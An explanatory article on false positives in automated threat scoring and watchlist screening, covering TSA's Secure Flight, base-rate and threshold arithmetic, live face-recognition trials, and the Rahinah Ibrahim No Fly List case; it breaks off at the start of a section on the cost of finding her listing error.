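# False positives in automated threat scoring and pre-emptive security action

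## What pre-emptive security systems do and what counts as an error

A pre-emptive security system uses records, software, rules and staff to stop harm, such as an attack, theft or break-in, before it happens. Its operators estimate who or what is likely to cause the harm, then stop, block, detain or attack that target first. This is pre-emptive action, which police and armed forces also call interdiction. Errors include false positives, which are alarms about or actions against targets that were no threat, and false negatives, or misses, which are real threats that get through.

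Airline passenger screening is probably the example most people have encountered. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers through a programme called Secure Flight, which it began introducing in January 2009. *Secure Flight* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the programme worked then.

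### From a booking to a boarding pass

When a passenger books a flight, the airline collects their full name, date of birth and gender and sends these to TSA, along with the itinerary and any passport details it holds. Software in TSA's Secure Flight program then compares them with watchlists, which are lists of people or identifiers that an organisation checks travellers, customers or passers-by against. Secure Flight started with two: the No Fly List, of people who may not board, and the Selectee List, of people whom officers must search more thoroughly.

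The comparison produces a pool of potential matches. The software clears travellers who successfully contested an earlier misidentification, if they entered their "redress number" when they booked. TSA analysts review the rest by hand, using classified and unclassified sources, to rule out people who only resemble someone on a list. If they cannot rule out a match to certain lists, the airline receives a "passenger inhibited" message and cannot issue a boarding pass. At the airport, airline staff check the traveller's identity document, then send corrected details for a new match or telephone Secure Flight. In the end, the traveller boards as normal, boards after a search, or is not allowed to board.

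List matching cannot catch someone who is not on a list. On 25 December 2009, a man who was not in the government's database of known and suspected terrorists tried to set off a bomb on a flight to the United States. GAO reports that TSA responded by also using rule-based lists from April 2010. TSA analysts use current intelligence to identify factors that may indicate higher risk and turn them into rules. Customs and Border Protection runs the rules against its data on international travellers and returns the names of those who match. Those passengers get the fuller search even though no one had named them as suspects.

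TSA also began to give passengers threat scores, which are numbers or categories that express how likely a target is to be a threat. It tested the scores on some frequent fliers in 2011, and from October 2013 it scored every passenger whom it had not already marked as high risk or found on a list of preapproved travellers. TSA used the scores only to decide who got the quicker check, in which passengers kept their shoes and belts on. It had adjusted the software in March 2013 so that it could also identify high-risk passengers, but officials told GAO that they had no immediate plans to use it that way.

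### The parts of the chain

Secure Flight has seven parts, which most pre-emptive systems share in roughly the same order: records, score, threshold, decision time, human review, action and audit.

The records are the bookings and the watchlists, and each watchlist entry is itself the result of an earlier decision. The appeals court ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Opinion About the No Fly List* (2026) describes how names are added. Other agencies nominate people to the Threat Screening Center, a multi-agency body that the FBI administers, and the Center decides whether to add them to the terrorist watchlist. For the No Fly List, a person must also meet one of four further criteria, such as posing a threat of violent terrorism and being "operationally capable" of it. Officials therefore judge that a person is dangerous, perhaps years before any flight, and a computer later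 matches a passenger to that person, so either step can be wrong even when the other is right.

The simplest score is a plain match, which is either yes or no. Even then, the system has a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert or acts. In name matching, the threshold is how closely a name must resemble a listed name to count as a potential match. TSA wanted software that would find listed people without, in GAO's words, "an unacceptable number of misidentifications". These aims conflict, because a looser match finds more listed people but also more people with the same or similar names. An alert is the system's report that a target has crossed the threshold or matched a list.

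Decision time is the interval between the alert and the last moment when acting would still help. Secure Flight gives airport officials ample decision time. It starts notifying them of passengers on the No Fly and Selectee Lists 72 hours before departure, and of those on a later, expanded selectee list 26 to 29 hours before.

Human review covers the analysts who check matches and the officers at the checkpoint. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Staff also make mistakes because they are tired or unsupervised. GAO found that between May 2012 and February 2014, checkpoint officers made errors in carrying out Secure Flight's decisions about which screening each passenger should get. TSA's own inspectors blamed many checkpoint failures on a lack of supervision, and noted that people start to skip steps because checking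 documents all day is tedious.

The action is what happens to the target. By 2014 Secure Flight gave each passenger one of four results: quicker screening, standard screening, enhanced screening or no boarding. Enhanced screening adds a pat-down and either an explosives test or a hand search of bags, electronics and shoes.

Audit means keeping a record of each decision and having someone examine it. When GAO reviewed Secure Flight, TSA had no measure of how often the system matched people wrongly, and it lacked timely and reliable information even about the matching errors it had discovered. Redress, which depends on the same records, is the procedure by which a person the system wrongly flagged can have the error found, corrected and compensated. In practice, a redress scheme may offer correction without compensation, or neither. In American air travel, people seek redress through the Department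 of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP).

Systems outside airports have the same parts. A roadside camera reads a number plate, software compares it with a list of stolen cars, and a police officer pulls the driver over. An air-defence crew watches a radar track, has perhaps a few minutes to decide whether it is an airliner or an attacker, and may fire. A bank or an online platform scores an account for fraud and suspends it, sometimes with no employee involved until the customer complains. A bank can unfreeze the account in an afternoon. Network security software can flag traffic as a possible intrusion and disconnect the machine in under a second. These systems differ most in how much time they allow for a decision and how much of the action can be undone.

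### Four measures of error

Anyone who wants to compare such systems needs four quantities, and they are easy to confuse:

- The **base rate** is the share of real threats among everyone screened.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of real threats that the system flags.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless targets that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that concern real threats.

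The most important distinction is between the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless targets that are flagged, and precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. An agency can truthfully report that it flags only a tiny share of harmless travellers even though nearly all its alerts are false, because attackers are so rare among passengers. Calculating either figure requires knowing which targets were harmless, and how hard that is depends on the type of error.

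### Wrong person, wrong fact, wrong forecast

Mistaken identity occurs when the system flags the wrong person, such as a passenger who shares a name, and maybe a birth date, with someone on a list. A passport or photograph is usually enough to correct the error, and Secure Flight's manual review and airport checks exist largely for this purpose.

In a wrong-fact error, the system has the right person, but something in that person's record is false or out of date, such as a typing error, an informant's lie, or an arrest that led nowhere. A passport isn't enough to prove the error. Someone has to open the file and trace the entry to its source to find the correct fact.

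In a wrong forecast, the system identifies the right person and every recorded fact is true, but the person would have done no harm. Suppose officials bar a traveller from flying because they think he may attack an aircraft, and he then attacks nothing. He may have been harmless all along, or the ban may have stopped him. The forecast was about what he would do if he boarded, and he never boarded. Researchers who study prediction call the general problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are seen only for cases in which nobody intervened.

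Letting him fly would not show whether the forecast was wrong either. If it gave a one in a hundred chance of harm, he would probably fly without incident even if the forecast was right. An agency could measure its forecast errors by leaving alone a group of people it scored as dangerous and counting how many did harm, but few security agencies would volunteer to try this with a No Fly List. Milder actions leave more evidence, because officers who search a passenger before allowing boarding at least learn what was in the bag.

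In its 2015 brief in *Latif v. Lynch*, filed for several men challenging the No Fly List, the American Civil Liberties Union argued that no reliable indicators predict a future terrorist act and that the government had not used basic scientific methods to test its predictions. When the case later reached a federal appeals court as *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), Judge Fisher agreed that a listing involves predicting future crime but held that this alone does not make the criteria unconstitutionally vague. The Supreme Court had already allowed such predictions in pretrial detention of juveniles and in death sentencing.

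The plaintiffs reasonably replied that in those settings a judge had first found probable cause or a court had convicted. They added that the accused had a lawyer and a hearing and could see the evidence, and that the predictions rested on decades of judicial practice. Fisher answered that these points bore more on due process than on vagueness. That may be right as law, but it doesn't address the empirical complaint, because a clear criterion can still predict badly.

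The litigation also did not establish whether the four remaining plaintiffs were dangerous. The government alleged that two of them had received weapons training in Somalia and that another had voiced support for violent terrorism. For the fourth, it gave only one sentence, citing concerns about "the nature and purpose" of a trip to Yemen in 2010. Fisher stressed that nobody had decided in the case whether the allegations were true. According to the ACLU (2019), which represented the men, prosecutors had never charged any of them with a crime and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years. The lack of charges does not prove that the four were false positives, since the evidence may have been secret or too thin for a trial. Nine years without an attack does not show that the listings were justified either, for the reason already given.

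A real dispute can also involve more than one kind of error. Saad bin Khalid, an American citizen whose case The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, first faced enhanced screening in 2012, at 16 or 17, and could not board a flight home from Pakistan in 2019. The government's unclassified summary cited an association with a known terrorist organisation and his "candor" in a 2012 FBI interview. Khalid denied having any such association or any wish or ability to do harm, in effect claiming that the forecast was wrong. He also suspected that the listing relied on unreliable statements by his estranged mother, which would be a factual error. Outsiders cannot tell which complaint is sound, if either is, because TSA withheld part of the evidence.

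The judges read the secret material and upheld the listing in April 2026. They asked whether TSA's administrator had adequate grounds for the decision, as courts reviewing an agency normally do. A listing can pass that test and still be a false positive if the person is harmless, because even careful officials with good evidence can be wrong about who is a threat.

### Wasted alerts and wrongful actions

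Most false positives in passenger screening probably never affect the passenger. The software flags a possible match, an analyst sees that the birth year is wrong, and the traveller prints a boarding pass without knowing that anything happened. This is a wasted alert, and it takes a few minutes of the analyst's time. A wrongful action is one that affects a harmless target, such as a search, a missed flight or a ban. "Wrongful" here means mistaken, and the action may be entirely lawful. Some cases fall between the two. A traveller may lose an hour or miss a connection while the airline telephones Secure Flight, and the agency may well count the case as a successful clearance.

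The difference between an alert and the action that follows it also matters for missed threats. An earlier American system, CAPPS, selected passengers for extra screening of their checked bags. On 11 September 2001, all five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 77 were selected, three by the system's own criteria and two because their identification was inadequate. Selection did not lead to an extra search at the checkpoint, and all five boarded. A better score would not have stopped them unless it had led to a different action.

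### Who bears the cost

A false positive harms the target first and usually most. A search takes minutes, but a ban can last for years and carries a stigma that the law may not recognise. In Khalid's case the court held that injury to reputation is not by itself a constitutionally protected interest, and that national security outweighed his "individual travel preferences", since he could still travel by other means. Those other means are of little use to someone whose life is split between Pakistan and the United States.

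His family is harmed too. Relatives miss visits and funerals, give up trips they had booked together, or lose the income from a job that required flying. They are not listed themselves, so they have nothing to appeal, and a redress scheme designed for the listed person does not help them.

False positives take up the agency's staff time and later lead to legal fees. The offices that ran Secure Flight received about $93 million for it in fiscal 2014, part of which paid for analysts to clear people who should never have matched. False positives also affect other travellers, though less visibly, because an officer busy with a harmless passenger has less attention for everyone else. TSA used the same reasoning when it expanded its quicker lanes, telling GAO that spending less effort on low-risk travellers would let it concentrate on riskier ones. It aimed to make half of all passengers eligible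 for those lanes by the end of 2014.

Loss of public trust is the hardest of these harms to measure. Khalid objected that the listing standards could allow officials to consider race, ethnicity and religion. TSA agreed that listing him for being "a young Muslim male with Pakistani roots" would be improper and denied having done so, but the public cannot check the denial because the file is sealed. People who doubt it may become less willing to talk to investigators, particularly when what a teenager openly tells the FBI in an interview can be cited years later as one of the reasons for a ban. New uses of the data may add to the doubt. View from the Wing's *Passenger Data Meant To Stop Terrorists Is Now Helping ICE Ambush Travelers*, a travel blog post, reports more than 800 immigration arrests from TSA's sharing of passenger information.

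## How base rates and thresholds decide how many harmless people are flagged

An invented airport example shows how low precision can fall when attackers are rare, even with very accurate software.

### Ten attackers among ten million travellers

Suppose that 10 million people fly and 10 of them plan an attack, a base rate of one in a million. The screening software has a sensitivity of 99%, so on average it flags 9.9 of the 10 attackers. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless travellers. The precision, the share of alerts that identify a real attacker, is 9.9 divided by roughly 10,010, which is about 0.1%, or one in every 1,011.

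Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does the same calculation for any numbers. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Of all travellers, b × s is the share who are attackers and are flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share who are harmless and are flagged. In the example, flagged harmless travellers outnumber flagged attackers by about a thousand to one. Better sensitivity hardly changes this, because software that caught all 10 attackers would still raise 10,000 false alerts. For half the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

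Operators can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more attackers. Engineers plot this trade-off as a curve, with the false-positive rate on one axis and sensitivity on the other. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, so the agency needs better data or a better model to catch more attackers without more false alerts.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

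The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which looks at software that searches a network's activity logs for break-ins. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge what an alarm means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

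The main example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted break-ins a day and groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so two in 100,000 events are hostile. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are real. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the network's one security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognise attacks.

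The number of false alarms staff will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate was a guess too. When Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Some that looked for signatures of past attacks came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks.

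Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) still found relatively high numbers of false positives and argued that researchers should analyse them as closely as real detections. The same arithmetic applies to gun-detection cameras in schools and to Austria's passenger-data office. That office had confirmed 51 matches among about 7.6 million records, according to EDRi's *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019).

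### What a second test adds

One remedy is to test the flagged people again. How much this helps depends on whether the two tests make mistakes about the same people. The table continues the airport example with a second test that also catches 99% of attackers and, used alone, would also flag 0.1% of harmless travellers.

| Screening | Attackers flagged | Harmless travellers flagged | Precision |
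|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second test, independent of the first | 9.8 | 10 | about 50% |
| Second test, repeating 10% of the first test's false alerts | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Second test, repeating half of the first test's false alerts | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Two tests are independent here if harmless travellers flagged by the first are no more likely than other harmless travellers to be flagged by the second. If so, the second test removes 999 of every 1,000 false alerts and lowers the expected number of attackers caught by 0.1.

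Real tests often share a source of error. If both programs read the same booking, a mistyped birth date, a last-minute ticket or an unlucky surname can cause both to flag a harmless traveller. Even if each test wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless travellers overall, the second could wrongly flag 10% or 50% of those the first has already flagged. An agency therefore has to measure the second test on people whom the first one flagged. A bag search or a look at a passport usually adds more than another score computed from the same file, because it brings in new evidence.

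Waiting can also bring in new evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma as Axelsson: acting on every signal is costly, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies". These are only an option when a delayed response would still be in time, which is often true for a suspicious user account and seldom true for an approaching aircraft.

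### When acting is worth the harm

Whether an agency should act despite low precision depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much a correct flag prevents.

Suppose that someone the agency has flagged is a real threat with probability p. Let H be the harm of acting against a harmless person, L the loss from an attack, and e the chance that acting prevents the attack. If the agency does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it harms an innocent person with probability 1 − p, and an attack still goes ahead with probability p(1 − e), so the expected loss is (1 − p)H + p(1 − e)L. Acting is the better choice when

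(1 − p)H < peL

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + eL)

Suppose H is $10,000, perhaps the cost of a ruined trip and some legal help, and L is $1 billion. That loss is equivalent to about 150 deaths at the $6–7 million that *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) gives as a common value for a life. If acting always works, e is 1 and the threshold is about one in 100,000. Each flagged traveller has a one in 1,011 chance of being an attacker, which is far above the threshold, so the agency should act against everyone it flagged, including all 10,000 harmless people. This does $100 million of harm to the harmless people and prevents $9.9 billion of losses.

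Now suppose attackers the agency stops at the airport nearly always find another target, so that e is 0.01. The threshold rises to one in 1,001, and one in 1,011 is just below it. The harm is still $100 million, but the agency now prevents only $99 million of losses.

Nobody seems to know what e is. The classic evidence comes from the metal detectors American airports installed in 1973. Hijackings fell, but according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the econometrician Enders found that kidnappings and other hostage-takings replaced them one for one. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's research database, describes a meta-analysis in which tighter airport security was also followed by a rise in attacks other than hijackings, though four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988.

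Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors*, reply that switching is far from inevitable. Research on ordinary crime often finds that crime also falls in places the new measures did not cover.

An e of 0.01 is probably too pessimistic. Even if every hijacker turned to kidnapping, the number of incidents would stay the same but the losses might fall, since a destroyed airliner can kill hundreds of people. The effect also depends on the action taken, because a man whom an airline turns away can attack a railway station that afternoon, while a man in custody cannot. American officials could not have settled the question from their own data. The Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?*, an article by Mueller, reports that Congress's auditors criticised the TSA in 2017 because it could not evaluate how far its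 layers of security deter attacks.

H varies at least as much as e. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to eL, so raising H a hundredfold, to $1 million, has the same effect as cutting e from 1 to 0.01. Someone who cannot fly for nine years, like the plaintiffs in the No Fly List case, might well put the harm that high. A search, by contrast, might cost a traveller $20 in lost time. At that value of H, if a search always stopped the attack, the rule would favour searching all 10 million people without scoring them, which is roughly what airports do.

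When H is as large as L, the threshold is at least one half. Suppose an air-defence crew is deciding whether to fire on an aircraft that may be a full airliner, and the attack it fears would kill about as many people as the airliner carries. The crew should fire only if it believes the aircraft is more likely hostile than not.

The rule requires a probability, and many systems do not produce one. A face-recognition score, for example, measures how alike two faces are. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), a British government table, gives a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at Holyhead. A score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that the person is the listed one, because that chance also depends on how many listed people are walking past.

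Operators adjust such thresholds, at least informally, to the harm that errors could do. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, the president of the software firm Corsight AI contrasts a shopping mall that has 40 million visitors a year with police hunting an armed murderer. The mall's operators want an alert only when the match is nearly certain, while the police would look at footage on a weaker match because the possible loss is large and watching a video harms hardly anyone.

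### Does a catastrophic loss justify acting on a tiny chance?

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero. This partly supports an argument sometimes made for pre-emption on thin evidence, that the attack would be so terrible that even a very small chance of it is enough. In the airport example, a chance of one in 1,011 was already more than enough for any e much above 1%.

Some of the best numbers for this view come from two of its critics, the political scientist John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who studies the reliability of infrastructure. They calculate the benefit of a security measure as the probability of a successful attack, times the loss, times the reduction in risk, which is the same as p × L × e. They apply this to the FBI's counter-terrorism budget of about $3 billion a year, assuming that the spending reduces risk by 90% and that an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001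 would cause a loss of $200 billion. On those assumptions, the budget pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find that rate plausible enough.

The same method gives a very different answer for American homeland security as a whole. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) estimated that annual spending had risen by $75 billion since 2001 and assumed, generously in their view, that the increase had cut risk by 45%. To break even, it would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would each have caused $100 million in damage. In a later article, they counted 54 known Islamist plots or attacks in the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths. The spending is justified only in extreme cases, such as a nuclear bomb at Grand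 Central Terminal in New York once every 30 years, at a cost of $5 trillion. They argue that anyone who thinks such an attack likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism.

Their point about nuclear terrorism shows the most common mistake in the catastrophe argument, which is to combine the loss from the worst attack with the probability of any attack. An agency that uses the loss from a nuclear attack has to use the probability that this traveller is about to carry one out. If L is $5 trillion and e is 1, the threshold is one in 500 million. One in a million of the 10 million travellers in the example is an attacker, so every traveller seems to exceed the threshold. But those ten attackers are not carrying nuclear bombs, so the probability of a nuclear attack by any one traveller is far lower.

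Even for ordinary attacks, the example's base rate is much too high. Mueller and Stewart cite one terrorist incident for every 16.5 million flights on American airliners over a decade. At a hundred passengers a flight, that is one attacker in 1.65 billion passengers, so 10 million travellers would include 0.006 attackers on average. Acting against everyone flagged would then prevent about $6 million in losses on average, even if it worked every time, while causing $100 million in harm to innocent people. If an attack would cause $200 billion in losses, the losses prevented would again exceed the harm for any e above about 8%, but the agency would then need to know the probability of an attack that large.

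Attacks may be rare because security is tight. This is a fair objection, since the flight figures come from years of heavy screening. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorism deaths in the United States would have to rise thirty-five-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk came close to what regulators usually call unacceptable. They doubt that the plots officials have uncovered would have caused anywhere near that many deaths. Their answer makes the deterrence argument look weak for the $75 billion as a whole, but it doesn't refute the argument for each measure, and they themselves count hardened cockpit doors as good value.

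Worst-case reasoning can support any position or its opposite, as the security writer Bruce Schneier observes in a passage quoted by Mueller and Stewart, because action and inaction both have a worst case. The worst case for pre-emption is a war that starts over a mistaken alert, or a population that stops reporting suspects because it has come to fear the police. Harms like these belong in H, but analysts tend to leave them out. Mueller and Stewart mention the delay and inconvenience of false matches to the No Fly List only as an item excluded from their own tally of homeland security costs.

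On balance, the risk of a catastrophic loss can justify minor, reversible actions on very weak evidence, such as a second look or a bag search. It is a poor argument for bans and detentions unless the agency has estimated the probability of that catastrophe and has some evidence that acting would prevent it. Some people will reject this calculation because it allows a government to knowingly harm about a thousand innocent people for each attacker it stops, if the expected benefit outweighs the harm. Courts do not normally let the police detain someone on a 1-in-1,011 chance of guilt, however serious the suspected crime.

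### One trial, several error rates

Published error rates are easy to misread because they depend so much on the denominator, as a recent police trial in Australia shows. Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked vans in public places and used live face recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

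After about three months the force had scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. It published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is eight divided by the number of faces. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that dividing by the number of alerts instead measures something different, the share of alerts that were wrong. That share was 3.8%, more than 4,000 times the published rate.

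The final figures are similar. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports 1,380,882 faces and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. It again divides the incorrect alerts by the number of faces, which gives 0.00065%. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%.

Both percentages are correct. The smaller one is close to the false-positive rate, because nearly everyone who walked past was not on the list. A shopper who wants to know how likely the camera is to pick them out by mistake needs that figure, while an officer who has just received an alert needs the larger one. Neither percentage measures how many listed people walked past without setting off an alert. The force could measure that by adding volunteers' photographs to the list, sending the volunteers past the cameras and counting how many the system caught.

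Civil liberties groups wanted a different denominator, the number of people arrested. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who said that the true error rate would emerge only after all 122 people arrested had been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. This confuses mistaken identifications with arrests that don't lead to convictions. If a camera correctly identifies a woman who missed a court date, a later acquittal doesn't make the identification wrong. But Rowlings is right that a correct match cannot show that the police had good reason to arrest someone.

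The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine incorrect alerts led to an arrest or a complaint, but that officers asked each of the nine people questions. The questioning was therefore a wrongful action in the sense used earlier, though a mild one.

Error rates per face scanned also make it easy to overlook the total number of wrong alerts. If cameras scanned each of Western Australia's roughly 3.08 million residents once a day, they would raise about 20 wrong alerts a day at the trial's error rate, or more than 7,000 a year. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calculates that the number of faces scanned in the trial equalled about 45% of the state's population. Someone who passed a van twice would count twice in that figure.

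An accuracy figure can make a system look even better. Police in Essex, England, scanned 383,356 faces and received 61 alerts, one of them wrong, which Biometric Update reports as an accuracy of 99.9997%. With the cameras off, the police would have missed the 60 people the system correctly found, but the same calculation would still have given an accuracy of about 99.98%.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference reliably.

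### Why listed people are easier to find than unknown attackers

About 97% of the alerts in Western Australia were correct, compared with 0.1% in the airport example, partly because the base rate was higher. The cameras correctly identified listed people 283 times in 1.38 million faces, so at least one face in about 4,900 belonged to someone on the list. That is about 200 times the share of attackers among the imaginary travellers.

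The other reason is a lower false-positive rate. The face-recognition system wrongly flagged about one face in 153,000, while the airport software flagged one harmless traveller in 1,000. Software that looks for a listed person compares each face with a photograph, and few strangers look enough like that photograph to pass a strict threshold. Software that looks for an unknown attacker has to rely instead on traits such as an odd route or a late booking, which thousands of harmless people share.

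Swapping the two false-positive rates shows that both reasons matter. With the airport software's rate, the Australian vans would have raised about 1,380 false alerts alongside the 283 correct ones, for a precision of 17%. With the vans' rate, the airport would get about 65 false alerts for its 10 attackers, for a precision of 13%.

Even when police use a list of specific people, most alerts can be wrong. South Wales Police used face recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, and 2,297 of its 2,470 alerts (93%) were wrong. Engadget's *Police face recognition misidentified 2,300 as potential criminals* (2018) reports that the force blamed poor-quality pictures from Interpol and UEFA, European football's governing body, and its own inexperience with the technology. Longer lists also increase the chance of a false match, because the software compares each face with every photograph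 on the list.

Mistakes about listed people are at least easier to discover than wrong forecasts, because an officer can check a driving licence on the spot.

But the high precision in Western Australia concerns only identity, because police counted an alert as correct if the face belonged to the person on the list, whether or not that person should have been listed. The list included suspects, missing people and people under legal restrictions. Half of the 292 alerts concerned registered sex offenders, whom officers stopped and spoke to. The 122 arrests come to 42% of the alerts.

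## Wrong records and mistaken identity in watchlists

Officials create a watchlist entry, software copies it to other agencies' databases, and someone later matches it to a traveller or customer. Errors enter at each step, and a copied error can remain in other databases long after an official corrects the original.

### From nomination to match

In the United States, an official nominates someone for the terrorist watchlist on a form. If the Threat Screening Center accepts the nomination, it adds the name to its central database and marks which other lists should receive it. Software then exports the entry to those lists, which include TSA's No Fly and Selectee Lists, the State Department's database for checking visa applicants, border databases at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and lists for Canada and Australia. Classified evidence stays in a separate intelligence database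 called TIDE. When the person books a flight, applies for a visa or reaches a border, an official searches the local list and refers any possible match to the Center.

An official may see a name and a category without the reasons for them. Those reasons can also be weak. To list someone, agents normally need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that reasonably suggest involvement in terrorism. The executive branch wrote this standard and can make exceptions to it. Between 2004 and 2007, each agency followed its own rules instead of a common standard.

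### Rahinah Ibrahim and the upside-down form

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, was added to the watchlist during that period. Her case was the first No Fly List case to reach trial, so an unusual amount of the paperwork is public. The fullest accounts are the 2014 findings of the trial judge, William Alsup, and the 2019 opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

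In November 2004 Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a nomination form for Ibrahim. The form listed six databases, and agents were supposed to tick the ones she should *not* be added to. Kelley instead ticked the four he wanted her on: the visa database, the Selectee List, and the Canadian and Australian lists. By leaving the other two boxes blank, he put her on the No Fly List and in a border inspection database.

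The design made this kind of mistake dangerous because the default was the most severe outcome. An agent who ticked nothing would have submitted the person for every appropriate list. Nobody seems to have asked Kelley to confirm that he meant to stop her from flying.

His reason for nominating her remains unknown. A month later he interviewed her about her research, her husband, her travel plans and Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation she knew only from the news. She belonged to a professional association with a similar name, Jemaah Islah Malaysia, but Alsup did not find that Kelley had confused the two.

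On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter, on her way to present her research at a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from a hysterectomy and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her on the No Fly List and called the police, who handcuffed her, drove her to a cell and held her for about two hours. Paramedics had to give her medication there. A DHS inspector then told her her name was off the list, and she flew the next day after extra screening.

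She went on to Malaysia and tried to return to Stanford in March, but the airline would not let her board. The State Department had revoked her student visa on 31 January. Fifteen years later she still had not been able to return to the United States.

### How the suspicion outlived the correction

The Center had decided within about a day that Ibrahim did not belong on the No Fly List, but the revocation of her visa was still pending on 3 January, the day after her arrest. That day, a State Department official emailed a colleague about a group of pending revocations that included hers. The revocations were based on entries in the FBI file that took information from Kelley's form, and the official wrote that they contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official had no time to telephone each agent to find out why the FBI was interested, so the visa office would treat the FBI's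 decision to open an investigation as a sign that the person might be ineligible.

In February another official told the embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the approach was to revoke a visa first and sort out the issues when the person applied again. That official guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa. But the revocation added an entry to the visa database warning future officers that she might be inadmissible on terrorism grounds. Another department had now recorded an FBI agent's undeveloped suspicion as its own concern, without anyone adding evidence.

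Deleting the original would not have removed that entry. Alsup explained that a correction in the central database did not automatically erase data it had already exported, and that the State Department ran its visa database separately. The department's visa office keeps revocation files until the applicant is 90 and has not applied for a visa for ten years.

In December 2005 officials took Ibrahim off the Selectee List and, at about the same time, added her to the Canadian and Australian lists. They removed her from the central database in September 2006, restored her in March 2007 and removed her again that May. It is unclear from the trial record why they made the changes or whether they updated every other list to match. In October 2009 they put her back in the central database under a secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard. When she applied for a visa that year to attend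 her case, a consular officer refused it and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

Alsup likened such an entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the agencies to search every database for the 2004 designations, delete them or mark them as wrong, and swear that they had done so.

Kelley's slip probably does not explain everything that happened to her, though. Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, by an expert witness for Ibrahim, notes that nobody has clearly traced the most recent visa refusal to the 2004 listing. The visa office had revoked her visa because of the FBI's investigation, which existed regardless of how Kelley filled in the boxes. If he had filled them in as he intended, Ibrahim would have been searched at the airport instead of arrested, and consular officers would still have seen her name. The government later conceded that she had never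 been a threat, so the listing he intended would have been a false positive too.

The error also affected her family. Her elder daughter, an American citizen, set out from Kuala Lumpur in December 2013 to testify at the trial. DHS matched her to a watchlist record meant to help officers decide whether foreigners were admissible, a question that does not apply to citizens. Within six minutes, border officials saw that she appeared to be a citizen. But because the airline's data did not include her citizenship, they still sent the airline an email headed "possible no board request", and she missed the flight. Officials corrected her record the next day.

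### What it cost to find the mistake

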